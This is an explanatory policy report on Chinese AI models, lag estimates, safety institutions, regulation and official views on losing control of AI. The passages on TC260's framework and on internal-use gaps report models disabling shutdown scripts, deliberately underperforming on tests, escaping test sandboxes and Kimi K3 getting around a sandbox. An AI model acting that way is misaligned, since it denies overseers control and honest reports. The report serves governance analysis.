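Estimates from Epoch AI suggest that a country with limited compute can follow closely behind the leaders in AI capability. Epoch estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5, released the previous August. The two models score 148 and 150 on Epoch's index of general capability. However, Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5's training compute speculative, and later developers can learn from earlier ones, sometimes by copying their models' outputs. Compute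 matters more for getting ahead and for serving a model to many users.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. This made it the largest open-weight model known at the time. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, dates the release of K3's weights to 27 July. K3 consists largely of 896 specialised sub-networks and uses only 16 of them at a time, plus two shared ones, so each step takes far less computation than running the whole model would.

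Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests, with a score of 57.1, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It was also the first open model to lead WebDev Arena, a ranking for building websites. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places it just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. By mid-August it was third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

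CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reported that in March 2026 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 2.7% on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The percentage means little because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. If the leader had 1,500 points, the gap would be about 40 points, and under the usual formula for these ratings voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, but voters judge answers to everyday questions, many of which are easy for frontier models, so the gap may be larger on harder tasks.

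### Measuring the lag in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. The lag shows how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, but an open model could take more or less time than that to reach 60.

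Epoch AI's main estimate of the gap between open and closed models uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January, up from three months in October 2025. Their data end in May, before the release of Kimi K3.

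The average is quite uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. The confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

The estimated lag is mostly longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, the strongest open model in that field in October 2026. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, but its estimate covers only cyber tasks and two Chinese models.

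| Estimate | Models compared | Task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models | One general index | 3.4 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | Average of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two Chinese models and the frontier | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
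| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The British range and Epoch's general estimate cover different skills, so they can't be combined to show that Chinese AI as a whole is four to seven months behind. Most of the estimates also compare open models with closed ones. This only approximates a comparison of China with the United States, since OpenAI has released open weights and Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through its own servers. The approximation works fairly well for now because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models.

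The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may tune models to well-known tests, or the questions may leak into training data. But two other problems could exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor installation can lower the scores. The same analysis notes that when testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model has more chances to pass a threshold by luck.

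All these lags are also measured from release dates, so they exclude any lead from models that companies keep for internal use. "Months behind" is a sound summary of the evidence, but a government should not base a treaty threshold on any one figure.

### Safety research and tests

China also leads in the number of papers on responsible AI, with 812 in 2025 to America's 394, a sharp reversal from the year before, according to CIW, citing the AI Index. The category includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety, so the total does not show how many researchers work on keeping control of very capable systems.

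Zeng Yi, who argues that superintelligence development should slow down, led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) with a Cambridge researcher for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation. The paper names crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing dangers because they already cause harm. It places loss of control, deception and self-replication in a separate category of catastrophic risks and describes the conditions that could trigger them as poorly understood. For these risks, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut the system down.

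This is close to what many Western safety researchers recommend. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, along with experts from Britain, France and Brazil, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, which make several of China's best-known open models. The analysis does not cover military uses.

Published tests of Chinese models provide more evidence about capability than about safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published as code but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaw behind each fix and wrote a working attack that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An open Chinese model can therefore develop serious cyberattacks. The test does not show how often the model would refuse a criminal's request, though refusals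 may matter less for a model that people can modify.

Several Chinese institutions, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, run their own tests of AI models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that these tests cover subjects ranging from answers that might harm China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, and that their quality is sometimes unclear. A foreign government would have trouble relying on the results if it could not examine the methods.

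### CnAISDA

These three institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, and "network" describes its structure more accurately than "association".

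China linked existing universities, laboratories and research groups into an AI safety network, as Canada, France and India had done, rather than setting up a new government body as Britain and the United States did. The network's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Several of its experts have publicly warned of catastrophic risks. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry, is an unusual member because it had done little on AI policy abroad. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to speak for development.

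The British and American institutes conduct research and work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with, for example, biological or cyber attacks. As of June 2025, CnAISDA did no testing of its own. Its main job was to represent China in talks with foreign counterparts, and it imposed no requirements on Chinese developers. Its leaders said they had the government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear. Singer and colleagues think the network structure suited the government because the government did not have to choose one institution over the others.

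CnAISDA gives foreign governments well-connected experts to talk to outside the United Nations, where China usually prefers to discuss such matters. This is useful for agreeing on tests and definitions. But as Singer and colleagues describe it, CnAISDA could not itself provide an official Chinese assessment of Kimi K3 if another country wanted one. It would have to ask a member institution and rely on the company to cooperate.

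### Open-weight release

Open models help China's claim to lead because other countries can use them without an American company's permission. Chatham House reports that Kimi K3 is much cheaper to run than the leading American models and that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. It argues that China's bid to shape global rules would make little progress without such models. Chinese scholars also make a moral case. In *Beyond the AI race* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance describes AI as a global public good that countries should share through open innovation and training.

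K3 is accessible, but not equally to everyone, because running it takes a lot of hardware. At about four bits per parameter, its weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory requires at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university in a poor country would probably have to rent a copy from a hosting company or use a smaller model. Smaller models are improving quickly, though. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

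Open weights also let outside researchers test a model as often as they like, examine its internal workings and publish what they find without the developer's consent. But researchers cannot learn from the weights what data the model was trained on or how the developer filtered it. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's data for 2025, developers released 80 without their training code.

Release is permanent, which is a drawback for safety. When the Trump administration wanted two of Anthropic's models offline, it could press the company to disable access worldwide. Moonshot could not disable access to K3 in this way, because copies are now on computers it does not control. It cannot see how people use those copies or block a criminal's account. A user with enough skill and hardware can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The Chinese government could order Moonshot to stop publishing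 new versions, but it could not make foreign users delete K3.

The lag therefore also gives governments time to prepare. If a closed American model gains a dangerous ability, such as writing attacks on common software, they may have only about half a year before an open model has it too. They can use that time to repair software, and defenders can use open models to find flaws. The warning is more useful for protecting browsers, which update automatically, than for countering a biological threat, where a defence can take years. Few governments have prepared. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had stable arrangements for a group of tasks that includes overseeing open-source AI.

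China may not keep its models open. Government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download the companies' model weights, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Chatham House. Restricting downloads would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also take away much of what China offers poorer countries, and it would not affect copies of Kimi K3 already held abroad.

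## How China regulates AI at home

China has no general AI law. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has issued narrower rules since 2021. These give officials close control over public chatbots' answers but cover much less of what happens inside a company before release. The government addresses the risk of losing control of AI mainly through non-binding guidance.

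### How officials make a rule

New AI rules in China usually start with a worry inside the Communist Party. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the first binding rule on algorithms to 2017, when the party turned against ByteDance's news apps. Algorithms chose what the apps' users saw, and the party feared losing its power to set the public agenda. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft for comment in August 2021 and issued the final rule with three other agencies on 31 December.

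People outside government can change a rule while it is being written. Academics and journalists had documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and the final rule on algorithms included protections for the workers. Tencent popularised the neutral term "deep synthesis", which officials then used instead of "deepfakes" in the next rule.

Consultation can also weaken a rule. The CAC's draft on generative AI, published in April 2023, required a chatbot's training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought might be impossible. The final version is much less strict and requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

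Technical standards usually come last, and turn general duties into tests that a company can run. TC260, a committee under the CAC, writes many of them. In September 2024 it published its first AI Safety Governance Framework, a survey of risks and remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that four months later TC260 had a draft list of the standards needed to put the framework into practice, and that some of those, on labelling, have since taken effect. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the annual updates to the framework keep the CAC influential.

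These documents differ in legal force. The national legislature passes laws, and ministries and agencies issue binding rules under those laws. Some national standards are mandatory and others are only recommended. The government uses policy opinions and frameworks to tell companies and officials what it wants, but a company does not break the law just by not following them.

| Instrument | Issued | In force | Legal force |
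|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Binding rule |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Binding rule |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Binding rule |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Binding, with a mandatory standard |
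| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | National law |
| Measures on human-like interactive services | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | Binding rule |
| Opinions on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | – | Policy document |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | – | Recommendations |

The Cybersecurity Law ranks highest but requires little of AI developers in particular. A recent revision added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. *AI Safety in China #23*, published by Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, concludes that the revision creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not directly address dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Concordia AI sees the revision as part of a strategy of adding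 AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. Several groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted general AI laws, but these are only proposals.

### One chatbot from training to penalties

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is building a chatbot for the Chinese public, with a companion mode for lonely users. The generative AI measures already affect how its engineers train the model, because the company will later have to show that it obtained its training data lawfully and respected copyright and personal information rights. But it does not need permission to start training, however large the model is.

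Before launch, the company assesses the service's security. A TC260 technical document from February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, lists 31 risks to assess in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medicine. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

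The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything about politics or history.

This is a demanding test of content, but it does little to test for the most dangerous abilities. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which might be tolerable for biased remarks but not for instructions on making a pathogen. None of the five groups covers a model's ability to hack computers or evade its operators.

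The company then files the results with the provincial cyberspace office, which passes them to the CAC in Beijing. In practice, filing works much like applying for a licence, because the company needs the regulator's acceptance before it launches. Officials can test the model themselves. The company must also enter its algorithm in a national registry and submit details of the training data and a security self-assessment. A shortened version of each entry is made public. Smaller firms that build services on another company's approved model go through a simpler local registration.

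Regulators can hold back a whole market in this way. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules, then released several major products after the rules took effect in August.

Once the chatbot is public, the labelling measures apply. The company must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with a code that identifies the provider. A social media platform that receives the file checks for the hidden label and warns users. A user can ask for a version without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record for at least six months.

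The measures on human-like services add duties for the companion mode. Children under 14 need a parent's consent, and companies may not offer virtual partners to minors at all, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The final measures strengthened child protection but softened several other requirements.

If a chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop generating it, remove the material, correct the model and report to the authorities. The company must also act against users who use the service to break the law. TC260 has published guidelines for classifying and grading AI incidents, but Concordia AI notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

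Penalties for breaking the generative AI measures come mostly from laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for the most serious breaches. A large Chinese developer would probably fear suspension more than a fine of that size. By comparison, the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

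### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers the frontier dangers that the filing test omits, and sorts risks into three classes. TC260 drafted the framework under the CAC's guidance and released it at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Inherent risks come from AI's own models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Examples include false answers, poisoned training data and stolen model weights. Application risks arise when people or companies use AI, and include agents with excessive permissions, robots that injure people and automated cyberattacks. Derivative risks affect society as a whole, including its structure, environment, culture and ethics. This class also covers the possibility that AI escapes human control.

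Loss of control also appears in the other two classes. The inherent risks include models that break rules to finish a task, take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators or hide their real abilities. A boxed section describes cases reported in the industry, including models that changed or disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop. Other models recognised a test and deliberately did worse. Some broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The break-in at Hugging Face closely matches this last case. The application class includes agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

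The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress might go beyond what people can predict and control. One of the framework's five principles, preventing loss of control, calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

Much of this builds on version 2.0, published in 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 discussed the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to CNA, it also described how AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) noted that TC260 had called for consensus-based guidelines on catastrophic risks.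 Version 3.0 still calls for research into such guidelines.

The main change in version 3.0 is its attention to agents. It gives agents and robots their own risk categories and adds an appendix on managing agents from creation to retirement. Under the appendix, an operator should give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and revoke the agent's credentials when it is no longer in use. The Korean OhmyNews column *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares this to how a company hires, authorises and dismisses staff.

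The column also lists a five-level risk scale among the additions, though version 2.0 already graded risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The third version also recommends that regulators use "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies can try new products with more room for error.

The framework treats safety more broadly than most Western documents on frontier AI do. It counts foreign export controls as an inherent risk because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software. It also makes promoting innovation the first priority, though it calls for equal emphasis on development and safety.

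Chinese officials and scholars agree that the framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it was not mandatory but that regulators could use it as a standard for assessing companies. The foreign ministry said that the framework sets out recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

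Recommendations can still gain force later. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks.

The regulation of agents will show whether this also works for loss of control. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two economic ministries issued opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first systematic attempt to govern them. The opinions name "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for developers to be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour. CNA calls these requirements, but a legal analysis on Mondaq, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, classifies the text as a policy document. It adds that a company may still be liable under existing law if excessive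 permissions allow its agent to cause damage.

China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the world's first. If the standard includes the framework's advice on permissions and human approval, Chinese developers will have a binding duty that directly addresses part of the loss-of-control problem.

### What companies have promised

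In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems, and study frontier risks. The companies did not set a level of danger at which they would stop, and nobody can fine them for breaking the commitments.

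Zhipu had already promised more at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It joined Western companies in pledging to define the level at which a model's risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories were to publish their methods by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu missed that date.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a frontier risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines", which act as early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend work or deployment. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, mass persuasion and loss of control. It is similar to the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the laboratory does not make the leading Chinese commercial models, and companies such as Moonshot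 are not required to follow the framework.

Chinese companies have recently taken some practical safety measures. In the autumn of 2026, the briefings listed on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and restrictions on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. These measures are better evidence of caution than a signature on a pledge. But a company can reverse such a decision when a competitor releases a stronger model, and outsiders have no agreed threshold for judging it.

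State-backed bodies put some pressure on developers by testing their models, but a benchmark that shows a model is dangerous does not stop the developer from releasing it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control of human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

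### What the rules leave open

A model that a company uses only internally falls largely outside the rules. The generative AI measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and have it write code or conduct AI research without filing anything. Recursive self-improvement would probably begin this way, with a company using its best model to build the next one. The framework includes a warning about self-improvement, but its advice on research and development is voluntary.

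Other laws cover part of the danger. Since November 2025, operators of Chinese networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within an hour if they run critical infrastructure and within four hours in most other cases. They would probably have to report an escaped agent that damaged a network. They might not have to report one that escaped a test and did no serious damage, although it would be a useful warning. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, according to CNA. If the same thing happened inside a Chinese company, the government might not hear about it.

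No published Chinese rule sets a capability threshold that would stop a release. Officials could still block one, as they did in effect with the chatbots of 2023, and they could probably act faster than a government that had to prove its case in court. This discretion would help in an emergency but is less useful for an international agreement, because a foreign government cannot predict when the CAC would step in or check afterwards why it had not. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend setting capability thresholds before deployment, so the idea has support among Chinese experts.

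China also gives outside researchers no right of access to AI companies comparable to the state's. The generative AI measures give regulators considerable power to look inside companies by requiring providers to explain their training data and algorithms and to assist with inspections. Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies, but CNA reported that China has not proposed them and relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Open weights let researchers examine a model directly, but only after its release.

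AI rules in the EU and the United States also have gaps. The table compares China's rules with the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York has enacted a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| Question | China | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover models used only inside a company? | Mostly not | Only in part; research before release is exempt | Yes; large developers must assess catastrophic risk from internal use and report summaries to the state |
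| Does a capability threshold stop a release? | No published threshold | No fixed threshold; very large training runs bring extra duties, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No; developers publish their own thresholds and must follow their own frameworks |
| Do independent outsiders have access? | Regulators do; outside researchers have no right to it | The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model | No right to it; developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |

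California requires developers to disclose the most about their internal use of models, while the EU has the strongest written powers to examine and withdraw a model. China exercises more control before a public launch than either, but mainly over content. None of the three sets a fixed capability level at which a developer must stop.

American and Chinese definitions of catastrophe may be easier to reconcile. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* defines a catastrophe partly as an event causing at least billions of dollars in damage, and finds this consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters and with California's law. It also notes that TC260 recognises the same two routes to such a disaster, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore start from similar definitions, even though neither country's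 rules specify which models are too dangerous to release.

### Whether other countries copy China

China's rules were among the first in the world. In 2023 Sheehan predicted that they would influence other countries through the default settings of Chinese products, such as the content controls on language models in Indonesia. Open weights make this less certain, because a foreign company can retrain a Chinese model to remove its refusals. The duties to file, label and keep records do not spread with the models, because they apply to those who offer services in China.

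Similar rules elsewhere do not prove that other governments copied China. China required labels on synthetic content from January 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. But the European Commission had already proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, nine months before China published its first draft rules on deep synthesis. Both governments were responding to the same technology. Showing influence would require a foreign law that borrowed a distinctively Chinese device, such as the algorithm registry, or lawmakers who said they got the idea from China.

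South Korea takes China's AI rules seriously but has chosen a different approach. It follows Chinese policy closely and uses Chinese open models, yet its own AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is built around ten high-impact areas such as health, hiring and lending. OhmyNews contrasts this with China's focus on what an AI system does, and urges South Korea to set its own standards for agents before it has to accept someone else's.

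China is trying to shape international technical standards for AI agents. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, it launched an initiative to develop standards that would let agents from different makers identify, trust and work with one another, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). China already has a national document on agent identity that it could offer as a starting point. But the initiative is a proposal, and launching it does not mean that any international standards body has adopted China's approach. If one later did, Chinese companies would gain an advantage because they would already meet the standard.

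The framework seems aimed mainly at a domestic audience. TC260 publishes it in English as well as Chinese, and version 3.0 calls for closer international coordination of rules and standards. But Sheehan and Singer observed that China released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. They concluded that China was leading by example without laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement. There is still little evidence that others have followed that example.

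## What Chinese officials, scientists and companies say about losing control of AI

Officials, scientists and company heads in China have all warned that people could lose control of AI. Xi Jinping and his ministers present this as a danger that good governance can contain, while some prominent scientists talk about human extinction. Several leading companies, meanwhile, are trying to build systems that improve themselves.

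### How to weigh a Chinese source

A speech by Xi has the most authority, because ministries have to act on it and later documents quote it. But his speeches are usually general and leave the details to others. A foreign ministry spokesperson states the government's position to foreigners, often in reply to a question about another country's actions. A minister writing in an official journal speaks for a ministry and may stress the threats it handles.

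*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the theoretical journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Its editors approve everything in it, but an article signed by Xi carries more weight than one signed by the head of a research institute. Commentaries on the journal's website count for less than articles in the journal.

State newspapers follow the party line, but they also relay foreign news that doesn't commit anyone to a position. In September 2026 the *Global Times* relayed an American report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, as David Cowhig's translation blog shows. The authorities evidently tolerate such warnings, but that doesn't show they believe them. Think tanks and scientists speak mainly for themselves, even when they advise the government.

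### Xi Jinping and the foreign ministry

Xi warned of a "loss of control" of AI in June 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. On 17 July he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, a phrase he repeated in Shenzhen in November. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opens its survey of Chinese statements with a quotation from the July speech. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

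In the same speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report, interprets this as a veiled attack on American chip export controls.

"Control" is also a broad word in Chinese policy. Officials routinely call for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", which can equally describe a chatbot that follows censorship rules or a superintelligence that stays under human control. Two days after the speech, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website explained Xi's remark that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. The risks it lists include biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data, but it does not discuss a system escaping its operators.

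Xi made his most specific commitment in November 2024, when he agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That agreement restricts one use of AI but does not limit how capable AI may become.

On 15 September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI "from getting out of control", Rediff reported. His remarks followed a week of warnings from American researchers. He said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should play the main role. A day earlier, the ministry had dismissed American calls to slow down AI development as "fearmongering".

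The two statements are compatible because the ministry accepts that AI could get out of control but rejects the American remedy. Guo said China gives equal weight to development and security, and pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released the day before. He did not name any level of danger at which China would stop a project.

### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police. On 13 September he published an essay on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, *The New York Times* called the essay the most detailed high-level statement so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks.

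Chen begins by describing AI as the main arena of global technological competition, in Cowhig's translation, and says that innovation should be the driving force, with security as the baseline. He then lists six major risks. The first is to the party's political, institutional and ideological security, because hostile forces can use AI to fabricate rumours cheaply and in bulk (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of a fake video of Xi announcing something he never said.

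Chen also warned about cyberattacks. He cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, though he did not claim anyone had used them against China.

Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, points out that the essay does not mention human extinction. In the passages that foreign reports quote, the danger comes mainly from hostile people using AI, and it threatens the party's control of society. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that China's race to develop AI is inseparable from the need to preserve that control. The fear of the party losing control of society is different from the fear of humanity losing control of a machine, although the word "control" is used for both.

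Press coverage can obscure this difference. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) described the essay as a warning about "runaway AI capabilities". It also quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Chen's assessment accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. If the official is right, we have less reason to suppose that Chinese leaders privately fear extinction but avoid saying so. But an intelligence minister would probably put foreign enemies first anyway, so the order of Chen's list may reflect his job as much as the leadership's priorities.

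Commentators disagree about what the essay means for talks with the United States. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told *The New York Times* that Beijing was approaching the talks as an adversary and would not trade political security for a safety agreement. Thorbecke is more hopeful. In September, Calif, a Californian security company, used AI to find a way to take over a WeChat account within seconds. It told Tencent, WeChat's owner, which quickly fixed the flaw. An American and a Chinese company thus dealt together with a flaw that could have been used to spread false messages and steal data, Chen's first two worries.

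### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

*Qiushi* published a much starker warning in mid-November, a few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

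Readers disagree about how to translate *Qiushi*'s term, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). In English, an "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which AIs design better and better AIs until machines far surpass people, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". *Baofa* is also the word for a volcano erupting or a war breaking out, and Chinese has another word, *baozha*, for the explosion of a bomb.

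Under the looser translation, the article warns of a sudden jump in ability without endorsing a theory of its cause. The choice of translation matters for policy because a government that believed in the feedback loop would have a reason to monitor AI research inside companies. The warning itself depends less on the translation, since a threat to human survival is equally serious either way.

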